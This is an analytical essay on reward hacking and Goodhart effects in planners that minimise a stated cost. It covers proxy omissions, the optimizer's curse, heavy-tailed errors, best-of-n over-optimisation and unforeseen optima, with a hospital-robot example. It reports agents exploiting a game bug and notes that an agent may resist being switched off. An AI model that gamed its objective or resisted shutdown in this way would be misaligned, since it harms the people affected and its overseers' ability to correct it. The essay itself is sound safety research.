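This is probably the best support for LeCun's reply, but Neth finds the assumptions hard to meet. The person needs to know the sensitivity of every feature in every state, which means measuring how each one affects true utility. People use proxies because they can't do this. Keeping the other features constant is also difficult when nobody can measure them.

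His own suggestion is "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can, let the agent optimise it, and stop when things start to get worse. They then try to build a better proxy and repeat the process. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving. It won't necessarily find the best state, or even improve on the starting point, because things may get worse from the first step, but it stops the decline from continuing.

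People may find it hard to tell even roughly whether an agent is making things worse. The damage may appear years later, or people may blame the agent for a decline that has an unrelated cause. The agent may also resist being switched off. Even so, Neth thinks that keeping an agent willing to be switched off is arguably easier than finding the ideal proxy for every state. Designers of a planner would also have to limit how much a single plan can change, so that people have a chance to notice the decline before it is over.

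### Costs that never conflict

A designer might care about more than where the agent ends up, and want assurance that no step towards a lower stated cost can raise the true cost. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible in a Markov decision process. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some policy A scores higher than some policy B under the first function but lower under the second, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists. The same definition works for costs.

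Two functions can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. One may give every policy the same score, or both may rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only ways if the set of policies is rich enough, meaning that it includes a policy for which every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

Two costs can rank every route in the same order and still disagree about a gamble between routes. Suppose three routes have stated costs of 0, 4 and 10, and true costs of 0, 7 and 10. If the robot tosses a weighted coin that sends it down the first route 45 per cent of the time and down the third route 55 per cent of the time, the average is 5.5 on both costs. The middle route is better than the coin by the stated cost (4 against 5.5) but worse by the true cost (7 against 5.5). Such conflicts are avoided only if each route's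 position between the best and the worst is the same on both scales.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, because that set is still varied enough to produce it. Taken at face value, this means any cost that leaves out something that matters will conflict with the true cost somewhere.

However, a machine that follows the lowest-cost rule gains nothing from the coin, because the average of two costs is never lower than the smaller of them. Without the coin, the same route above has both the lowest stated cost and the lowest true cost. So the more relevant case for a planner is a finite set of policies, such as those that never choose at random. Here Skalse and colleagues show that, for any true reward, there is a proxy that differs from it in a meaningful way but never conflicts with it. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into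 a conflicting one. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so the reward function at the first such tie treats the two as equal but does not reverse the ranking of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails when the policies, plotted as points by how often each takes each action in each state, all lie on a single line.

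Knowing that a safe proxy exists helps designers little unless they can recognise it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. Omitting the kitchen from the proxy creates no conflict with the true values, but omitting the bedroom as well does, because the proxy then scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. Their rule of thumb is that it is fine to leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing left in.

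This rule isn't quite strict enough. Suppose the attic is worth 3, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 1.5, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the others, but the proxy still ranks the attic, at 3, above the bedroom and kitchen together, which it values at 2 instead of 3.5. To be safe, the omitted things must never differ between two options by more than the smallest difference in the proxy. For the hospital robot's three routes, that smallest difference is 1 minute, so leaving out harm would be safe if harm never differed by more than 1 point between routes. Weaving causes 3 points of harm and the other two routes cause none, so they don't meet this condition.

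Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any conflict, even between policies the agent would never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give such a policy a low score. They add that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which counts a proxy as hackable only if its best policy does worse than a chosen reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition.

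The world model can also leave out something that matters, because even a complete cost can't count what LeCun's abstract predictions omit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to such cases. If the set of policies is rich enough, two world models that rank policies differently will almost always rank some pair in opposite orders. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't guarantee a safe simplified world model. But the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before the reversals exceed a chosen size.

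### Why improvement can turn into decline

In Neth's example, true utility rose and then fell as the agent pursued the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for this pattern in machines that make a series of decisions. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target.

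They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in space, and all possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

The true reward and the proxy point in different directions. Suppose the agent starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, each step also takes the agent some way in the direction of the true reward, so both rewards rise. When the agent hits a face, it can't go straight on, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lead away from the true reward. Each further face forces another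 turn, after which the proxy rises more slowly and the true reward is more likely to be falling.

Neth's example has the same geometry, except that the boundary is curved. The gradients of the proxy, x, and the true utility, x + y, are 45 degrees apart. Starting from (3, 3), the agent increases x while y stays fixed, so true utility rises until the agent reaches the resource constraint at (3.58, 3). The agent then moves along the boundary to increase x further, and true utility falls.

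To estimate how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues experimented in small artificial worlds, such as grids, cliffs and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points.

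That figure shows that the pattern can arise in a simple set-up, but it isn't an estimate of how often real designers will run into it, because they don't draw their costs at random and their machines work in much larger worlds. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pan and others that is closer to practice. It used hand-written proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

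The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The agent should stop as soon as

`(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector)`

The left side is high when the agent moves in nearly the same direction as the proxy and low when the boundary has turned it far from that direction. If the left side is below the threshold, continuing would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle θ, whereas above the threshold it would lower none of them.

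This rule works very well in Neth's example with θ at 45 degrees, where the threshold is 0.71. The agent gains 1 unit of proxy per unit of distance on its way to the boundary but only about 0.55 once it starts to slide, so it stops at (3.58, 3) with a true utility of 6.58. But if the designers had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.17, and the agent would slide on until true utility was about 5.67, less than it started with.

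In their experiments, Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle, and the rule prevented every decline. But it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops when any of the possible true rewards might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. A planner that adjusts its plan little by little, as LeCun's can, could use a rule like this, but it would then no longer be choosing the action with the lowest cost.

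### When an omission is harmless

None of these results shows that leaving something out of the cost is always harmful. In the forum post *The reverse Goodhart problem*, the AI safety researcher Armstrong separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximising a proxy raises the true goal less than maximising the true goal would, is true almost by definition. The second, that maximising the proxy will eventually make the true goal fall, depends on what the goal is.

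To show this, *The reverse Goodhart problem* takes any true goal V and proxy P for which the second claim holds, and defines a new goal, 2P − V. Wherever V lags behind P, the new goal runs ahead of P by the same amount. In Neth's example, the new goal is 2x − (x + y), or x − y, which would suit someone who dislikes y and is glad when the agent drives it down to zero. So if we expect a decline, we must be relying on something we know about human values.

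Several replies to the post object that the new goal already includes the proxy. One compares the problem to aiming a rifle, where "you don't get the luxury of drawing your bullseye after you shoot". Designers start with what they care about and then look for a proxy, so they can't expect their mistakes to be fortunate ones. This seems right as a guide to what to expect, but it doesn't refute Armstrong's logical point, because the second claim still needs a reason.

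In a more natural example from the post, you care about the total welfare of a group, and your proxy is the welfare of whoever is worst off. If x and y are the welfare of two people under Neth's resource constraint, this proxy leads the agent to (3.32, 3.32), which also has the highest total. In general, because the proxy doesn't leave either person out, the total is at least 2m if the worse-off person has a welfare of at least m.

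A proxy that leaves out a feature can also work if the features it includes are always a better use of resources. Neth gives an example where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y loses 1 point of true utility and gains 2, so the state with the highest proxy value also has the highest true utility.

Leaving something out of the cost is safer still when it doesn't compete with the task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out in their model by assuming that every feature draws on the same resource. The hospital robot's cost doesn't include the condition of its wheels, but the robot will avoid damaging them in the middle of a delivery because broken wheels would slow it down. If the cost covers only the current delivery, however, the robot has no reason to keep its wheels working after the sample reaches the laboratory. It will accept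 any amount of wear that saves a second and doesn't stop it before it arrives.

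## Costs that are estimated with error

Suppose the designers repair the omission, so that the hospital robot's cost counts harm as well as minutes and leaves out nothing that matters. The robot still has to estimate this cost before it moves. It can't see how many people are in the next corridor, and in LeCun's design the world model and the critic both learn from a limited amount of data. The stated cost of an action is then its true cost plus an error:

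`C(a) = T(a) + e(a)`

An estimate is *unbiased* if its error is zero on average. Even if the robot's estimates are unbiased, their errors won't cancel out over many deliveries, as they would if it chose routes at random. The robot chooses a route because the estimate is low, and an estimate can be low either because the route is good or because the error is negative.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten routes each take 5 minutes, and the robot's estimates of those times have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 3.46 minutes on average. The robot will choose the route with that estimate, but the trip will still take 5 minutes.

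The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proved that it is general. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that needs only two inequalities. Let a* be the action with the lowest stated cost and b the action with the lowest true cost. Then T(a*) is at least T(b), and C(a*) is at most C(b). Subtracting one from the other gives

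`T(a*) − C(a*) ≥ T(b) − C(b)`

The right side is zero on average, because b is the same action whatever the errors are and its estimate is unbiased. So the left side is zero or more on average, which means the chosen action tends to cost at least as much as the agent estimated. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed, independent or equal in size.

The size of the effect depends on how many options the agent compares. The table gives the average error of the lowest estimate, in standard deviations, when all the options have the same true cost and the errors are independent and normal.

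| Number of options | Average error of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 3 | −0.85 |
| 10 | −1.54 |
| 100 | −2.51 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 |

These numbers come from the distribution of the most extreme of n errors. If F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x, and f(x) is the density of a single error, then the largest of n errors has density n × F(x)^(n−1) × f(x), because the other n − 1 must all be smaller. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the distribution of the lowest error is the mirror image of the distribution of the largest.

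The effect grows ever more slowly. With normal errors, the average is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations from zero. Even for the robot's 95 trillion plans, the limit is only about 8 standard deviations.

The average disappointment, meaning how much the actual cost exceeds the estimate, is largest when the true costs are equal. Suppose instead that three routes have true times of 4, 5 and 6 minutes, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1 minute. The robot then picks the fastest route 73 per cent of the time, and on average its trip takes 0.54 minutes longer than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from 0.22 in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. If the routes are 3 minutes apart, the robot picks the fastest 98 per cent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07 minutes.

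The curse is also weaker when the options share the same errors, because it comes from errors that differ between them. If two routes are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be a minute too high or a minute too low, independent errors make the lower estimate too low 75 per cent of the time, and half a minute too low on average. But if both errors come from the same source, such as a wrong figure for the robot's own speed, they are always equal and the curse disappears.

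This all applies even if LeCun's planner doesn't list its options. When it adjusts a plan to lower the estimated cost, some of the reduction will come from errors in the estimate. A trained network also makes the same error each time it sees the same input, so the robot could choose the same bad route every day. It can learn from the result only after it has taken the route, and if the network underestimated harm to a patient, the patient may already have been harmed.

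### When errors lead to worse choices

In the example with ten equal routes, the curse leads to disappointment but not to a bad decision, since no other route was better. If the agent knows nothing else about its options and all its estimates are equally reliable, the option with the lowest estimate is still the best choice.

The situation is different when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Yudkowsky gives an example with ten actions that can be restated in terms of costs. Five good actions each have a true cost of 10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Five bad actions each have a true cost of 40, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

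The lowest estimate among the good actions is usually between 6 and 9. Each of the five bad actions has about a 37 per cent chance of an estimate lower than that, so about 90 per cent of the time at least one of them has a lower estimate than every good action. The average true cost of the chosen action is about 37. An agent that chose at random would do better, with an average of 25.

If the agent raised every negative cost estimate to zero, it would choose a bad action just as often, because the good actions almost never have estimates as low as zero.

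### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the agent to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which describes how likely different true costs are before the agent looks at the estimate. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

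`corrected cost = m + k × (C(a) − m), where k = s² / (s² + σ²)`

The factor k is the share of the apparent difference from the average that the agent should believe. It is close to 1 when the estimates are precise and close to 0 when they are mostly noise.

If the true costs and the errors vary equally, k is one half. Suppose an action looks 4 points better than average. That 4 is the sum of a real difference and an error, and because the two have the same distribution, each accounts for 2 points on average. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 actions appears to be about 3.55 points better than average and is really about 1.77 points better, so the search is still worth doing even though half of the apparent gain is error.

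When every estimate is equally reliable, k is the same for all of them and the correction doesn't change their order. The agent chooses the same plan but has a more accurate estimate of its cost, which matters if it has to decide whether even the best plan is safe enough to carry out.

In Yudkowsky's example, the correction does change the choice. Suppose the agent's prior has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, matching those of the ten true costs. For the good actions, k is about 0.98, so an estimate of 7.7 becomes 8.0. For the bad actions, k is about 0.02, so even an estimate of −76 becomes 22.8. The agent then picks a good action almost every time.

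If the prior and the assumed error sizes are right, the correction removes the curse completely. The corrected cost of an action is its average true cost given the estimates the agent has seen. The agent chooses using only those estimates, so choosing introduces no bias.

Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probability distributions. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that recommends the remedy, make a similar complaint. One points out that the correction just produces new estimates, which may have their own errors.

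This is a serious problem because the agent will then select for errors in the correction. Suppose that in Yudkowsky's example the agent wrongly thinks its estimate for one bad action is as precise as those for the good actions, but judges the precision of the other nine estimates correctly. The correction leaves the estimate for that bad action almost unchanged, so the agent chooses it about 37 per cent of the time.

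Some of the prior can come from data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the options' true values come from a common distribution that the analyst can estimate. If the robot's cost estimates for many routes have a variance of 2, and tests show that the errors have a variance of 1, then the true costs have a variance of about 1. This works well for many similar routes, but it gives much less guidance about a plan unlike any of them, or about errors too rare to appear in the tests.

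### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's curse*. An agent that searches hard for a low stated cost will tend to find places where the stated cost is lower than the true cost, even if nobody made the estimates too low on purpose. Designers can at least ask what is missing when a cost systematically omits something, but unbiased errors have no direction until the search selects the underestimates.

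Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from a goal:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracked the goal in ordinary conditions, but selection leads to extreme conditions where it no longer does.
- *Causal*: acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Someone who builds a great many windmills changes the wind that the plan relied on.
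- *Adversarial*: other people exploit the measure for their own purposes. In a story about colonial India, the authorities pay a reward for dead cobras and people start breeding them.

The optimizer's curse is the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant say it "cannot be avoided", which is true in the sense that the best-looking option will tend to be worse than it looks. But they also note that selecting on a noisy measure usually gives a better result than not selecting at all. For safety, it matters more whether searching harder can make the result worse.

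### Why the largest errors matter most

The answer depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under the normal distribution. In a power law, for example, the chance of an error larger than x might fall in proportion to x^−2.5. Doubling x then makes such an error only about six times less likely, however large x is.

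Suppose half of the robot's routes really take 10 minutes and the other half take 11. The robot considers only routes whose estimates fall below some limit. If the limit is 6 minutes, a 10-minute route passes only if its time is underestimated by more than 4 minutes, while an 11-minute route must be underestimated by more than 5. If the smaller error is much more likely than the larger one, nearly all the routes that pass will be 10-minute routes. The table shows the percentage of passing routes that really take 10 minutes.

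| Estimate at most | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 minutes | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 6 minutes | 99% | 73% | 64% |
| 1 minute | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |

Here the normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 minute, the exponential errors have a mean of 1 minute, and the power-law errors are at least 1 minute and have the tail described above. The exponential and power-law errors always make a route look faster. Adding a constant to every estimate would bring the average error to zero without changing the order of the routes.

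With normal errors, a stricter limit always helps, because an error of 10 minutes is about 15,000 times less likely than one of 9. With exponential errors, each extra minute of error divides the probability by the same factor, so a stricter limit stops helping. With power-law errors, an error of 10 minutes is almost as likely as one of 9. If a route is then estimated to take 1 minute, we can conclude that the estimate is badly wrong, but we learn almost nothing about the route.

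El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more general results of this kind. In their setup, the agent tries to maximise a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error. For a cost-minimising agent, the measure would be the negative of the stated cost, and the goal would be the negative of the true cost. They keep only the top fraction of options by the measure, then let that fraction shrink towards zero.

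In one case, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, the average goal among the selected options rises to about 0.9 as selection gets harder, and stays there. If the error follows a power law, the average rises at first, then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. In the plotted example, the errors vary only 1/256 as much as the goal, so the measure and the goal have a correlation of about 0.99999 before selection. Selecting hard enough on that measure still gives no improvement in the average goal.

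They also suggest a rough limit on how selective an agent can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is ρ, the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14 per cent, but keeping only the top 1 per cent would require 0.99995, and taking the single best of a thousand options would require about 0.9999995. This rule is too strict in some cases. With normally distributed errors the goal never declines, and in one of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail, the harmful effect begins only when the agent selects about one option in four million.

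If the goal and the error both have power-law tails, the result of strong selection depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal has the heavier tail, an option with an extremely good score is usually extremely good, so strong selection works well. This might hold for a search for successful inventions, but it can't hold for a cost with a floor, because no action can be much better than one whose cost is already near zero. LeCun's lower bound therefore rules out the most favourable case, at least when it applies to the true cost.

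### When the worst actions have the largest errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results assume that the error is independent of the goal. In Yudkowsky's example the error depends on the goal, because the estimates are less reliable for bad actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give an example of such dependence, in which every option's error is zero on average and equally variable, but the errors of worse options have heavier tails. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the goal among the selected options falls without limit.

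A floor on the estimated cost may encourage this kind of dependence. If no estimate can go below zero, an action with a true cost of 5 can be underestimated by at most 5, while an action with a true cost of 1,000 can be underestimated by up to 1,000. Only the worst actions can then have the largest underestimates. How common such errors are depends on how the agent makes its estimates.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and classify the possible results by their effect on the goal.

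| Form | What happens to the goal as selection gets stronger | A case where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | It reaches its best value, and the measure stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | It reaches its best value, although its correlation with the measure among the top options falls to zero | Normal goal, less variable normal error |
| Weak | It stays below its best value | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
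| Strong | It falls to its worst value | Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is larger for worse options |

The names have different meanings in the 2024 paper, where the weak form means that further selection is useless and the strong form means that it is harmful. The earlier case of a power-law error and a goal between 0 and 1 is therefore strong in the 2024 paper but weak in the 2025 one, because the goal falls back to its average rather than its minimum.

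For a normal goal and a normal error, the result comes down to a single fraction. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Under strong selection,

`average goal ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × measure`

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as it was for the 100 actions. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without this assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, it is −0.25, so the options that look best are worse than average. But in that case the measure is negatively correlated with the goal even before it is used to choose actions, and designers would have a good chance of noticing.

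The strong form is harder to notice. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never below zero, and a very large error is likely only when the goal is close to zero. Strong selection therefore finds options with very large errors and almost no real value. If the measure has to exceed a high threshold t, the average goal is roughly 1/t^(b−1), where b now stands for how quickly the tail of the error thins out and the smallest possible error is 1. With a threshold of 10, the average goal is about 0.01 when b is 3 and about 0.001 when b is 4. A lighter tail makes the result worse, contrary to what the independent case suggests. Designers need to know which actions have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is, to judge the danger.

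### A wrong world model

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation system. The system shows a user content, the user says whether they would like more or less of some quality, and the system adjusts its next suggestion. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The designers must choose the size of the adjustments, and they test each size on a simulated user who is less easily influenced than the real one.

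Across 100,000 step sizes, scores with the simulated user and scores with the real user had a correlation of 0.8. The step size that did best with the simulated user scored 61,099 there but only 986 with the real user, while another step size would have scored 56,539 with the real user. A single wrong number in the model of the user therefore led the designers to choose a step size that achieved less than 2 per cent of the value available.

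El-Mhamdi and Hoang rightly say that this is not compelling evidence about real systems. But a planner with a learned world model could easily make this kind of error. For example, the robot might underestimate how suddenly people step out of doorways, and then choose the plan whose estimated cost is lowered most by that mistake.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that errors are unavoidable in any trained system because a network of limited size can't represent every function, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it has found the best settings. They conclude that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, and that developers should therefore limit it.

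The first part of this argument is convincing, but the second seems too strong as a general claim. An error doesn't have to be heavy-tailed or worst for bad actions, and if errors are light-tailed and independent, there may be no harmful point to find. Maier and colleagues reply, in effect, that designers can't tell a harmless error from a harmful one unless they can describe it mathematically. This is probably right for a new machine in a complicated environment, but where designers can check the true results, they can measure what happens as the search gets stronger.

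### Experiments with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling applies the lowest-cost rule almost literally. A language model writes n answers to the same request, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The stated cost is the negative of the score, and a larger n means a more extensive search.

In 2022, Leo Gao and co-authors developed a way to measure over-optimisation without asking people to judge every answer. They treated the scores of one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, as the true scores and trained proxy models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell.

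Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the same pattern, starting with a case that they can solve exactly. The proxy score x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the true score is proportional to x^12 × (1 − x). The two agree over most of the range, but the true score peaks at about 0.92 and then drops to zero. If the highest possible true score is 1, their formula gives the following averages:

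| Number of candidates, n | Average true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 or 13 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

The system does best with about a dozen candidates. With a thousand, it does much worse than if it had returned the first answer it wrote.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Under this theorem, the average true score either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Despite the theorem's name, the score may improve throughout. It may also improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout.

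Even this seems to require a further assumption, that the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles, or in the top 0.001 per cent, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good answer is then 49 per cent with one candidate, 93 per cent with six, 1 per cent with a thousand and almost 100 per cent with a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in tentative calculations with a different error distribution. So a designer who sees results improve again after a decline can't be sure they will keep improving.

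In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small language model. They used one reward model's scores as the true scores, and made a proxy by reversing the order of the highest-scoring summaries. The true score rose and then fell as the number of candidates, n, increased towards 1,000. When they reversed only the top 5 per cent, a softer selection rule that doesn't always take the top summary gained about 10 per cent over best-of-n from around 50 candidates. The experiment shows how much damage such an error can do, but not how often it arises, because they built the reversal into the proxy.

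Their second experiment used proxies whose errors came from training on data. It drew on 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 requests, and the gold standard was a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained much smaller proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from this gold model. They also ran versions with 25 per cent label noise to imitate disagreement between human judges, and they repeated each run four times. They then scored the answers to 800 of the requests.

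In some of these runs the true score peaked and then fell. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the true score from the start, so it was best not to select at all. This is better evidence that ordinary training errors can cause a decline, although the true score still came from another model and the proxies were tiny by current standards.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids the problem of an imperfect gold standard by testing best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy again rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased, so the decline was a real loss of correct answers. A more cautious version, which adapts pessimism from reinforcement learning, kept improving, which shows that the decline wasn't an unavoidable result of considering more candidates.

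If designers can measure true scores on a sample, they can also estimate how much search to allow. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the best n from a set of proxy and true scores. True scores are easy to get for mathematics problems. For the hospital robot, the designers would have to run many deliveries at each level of search and record the harm. They could learn a lot about near misses, but the rare, very large errors that matter most might not appear in any practical number of trials.

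## Actions the designers did not foresee

When the hospital robot can choose only from the three actions its designers listed, it weaves between people, which takes 4 minutes and has a true cost of 7. If its search also includes crossing the empty sterile room, it does that instead, which takes 2 minutes but has a true cost of 52.

A larger action space can never raise the lowest stated cost. If B contains every action in A and some others besides, the action that won in A is still available in B, so

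`lowest C(a) in B ≤ lowest C(a) in A`

The true cost has no such protection. Let H(a) = T(a) − C(a), which is whatever the stated cost leaves out or gets wrong. If the new options change the robot's choice from a to b, then

`T(b) − T(a) = [C(b) − C(a)] + [H(b) − H(a)]`

The first bracket can't be positive, because b has the lower stated cost. The second can be any size, so the true cost can rise without limit. For the sterile room, the brackets are −2 and +47, and the true cost rises by 45.

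New options can also help. A staff lift that takes 3 minutes and bothers nobody would cut the true cost from 7 to 3. An option with a higher stated cost than weaving changes nothing, however harmful it is, because the agent won't choose it. The dangerous additions are those that have a lower stated cost than the current choice but a much higher true cost.

Such plans may be very rare and still determine what the machine does. If one plan in a billion were like this, the robot's 95 trillion plans would include about 95,000 of them, and only one would need to have the lowest stated cost for the robot to choose it.

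### The optimum nobody listed

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes how designers can wrongly conclude that a machine will be useful. They consider one set of options, find the action with the lowest stated cost, and see that it would be good for people. But the machine searches a larger set, which also contains an action with a lower stated cost and a much higher true cost. For a machine that minimises costs, we can call this an *unforeseen optimum*. It requires only that the stated cost is misspecified for some action outside the designers' set, and that the search can find that action.

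Arbital's example comes from a 2009 talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should maximise the gain in how well it can compress its sensory data. Finding a pattern in data makes the data easier to compress, so he expected such a machine to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine could score much higher by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted strings look random, so the machine can't compress them until it gets the key, when it can compress them almost completely. Each new key brings a large gain, although the machine learns nothing about the world.

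Nobody built this machine, so the example shows only that an expert overlooked a high-scoring option that someone in his audience could see. Arbital suggests this happens because people who consider how a machine might achieve a goal tend to think of ways they would approve of, so the bad ways don't come to mind. This seems plausible, though one anecdote is weak evidence for it.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a small example from Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. The researchers rewarded agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock ran on. Even a designer who thought carefully about flying would not have foreseen this option.

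### Extremes

Yudkowsky argues that for most costs people might write down or teach, the lowest-cost action will be at an extreme edge of the action space and will look very strange to us. This claim about unforeseen optima is called *edge instantiation*.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard made an early proposal to give AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The faces would be tiny because a kilogram of matter makes a thousand faces that weigh a gram each, or a billion that weigh a microgram each, so a machine that maximises the number of faces has to make them as small as it can.

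The geometry also explains why designers would be unlikely to notice such a plan in testing. Suppose a plan has 20 settings, each between 0 and 1, and the stated cost steadily rises or falls as each setting increases. The lowest-cost plan is then at a corner, with every setting at one end of its range. A randomly chosen plan would have all 20 settings within 0.1 of their values at that corner about once in a hundred billion billion tries.

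Yudkowsky names two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that a machine can combine almost any goal with almost any level of intelligence. If it is true, a clever machine won't necessarily pursue what its designers intended. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the plan with the most extreme score on the written measure would also be the best plan.

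The argument also depends on the cost falling all the way to the edge of the range, which some costs don't do. A thermostat whose cost is the squared difference from 20 degrees will choose a temperature in the middle of its range. But if it can also choose how much fuel to burn to hold the room at exactly 20 degrees, and the cost ignores fuel, its fuel use may still go to an extreme.

An extreme plan can be foreseeable. The robot's designers could easily have predicted that it would brush past people's sleeves if its cost did not include distance from people. But they didn't think of it crossing the sterile room, even though crossing a room is an ordinary thing to do.

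### Measures that stop working

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four Goodhart effects. In one of them, extremal Goodhart, selection leads to conditions where a measure no longer tracks the goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the mistake to extrapolating a trend beyond the data that supported it.

For example, the hospital robot cannot count people in distant corridors, so its designers might use noise as a stand-in for the number of people it would disturb. When they measured corridors by day, the quieter ones had fewer people in them. But at three in the morning, the quietest route goes through a ward full of sleeping patients, so the robot would go that way and could wake them.

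The designers in this example overlooked that the link between noise and people depends on the people being awake. The problem isn't random error, because the noise meter works perfectly. It also doesn't require the designers to have overlooked an action, because the ward could have been on their list from the beginning.

Designers get less warning of extremal Goodhart than of the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse grows gradually as the machine compares more options, so designers can measure it and correct for it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that with extremal Goodhart, weak optimisation may show no sign of trouble, and slightly stronger optimisation may then make the machine choose something completely different. A good enough prior would fix this in principle, because it would include the chance that quiet places are full of sleeping people. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a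 prior can anticipate the problems with a plan that the machine chose because it scored well under that same prior.

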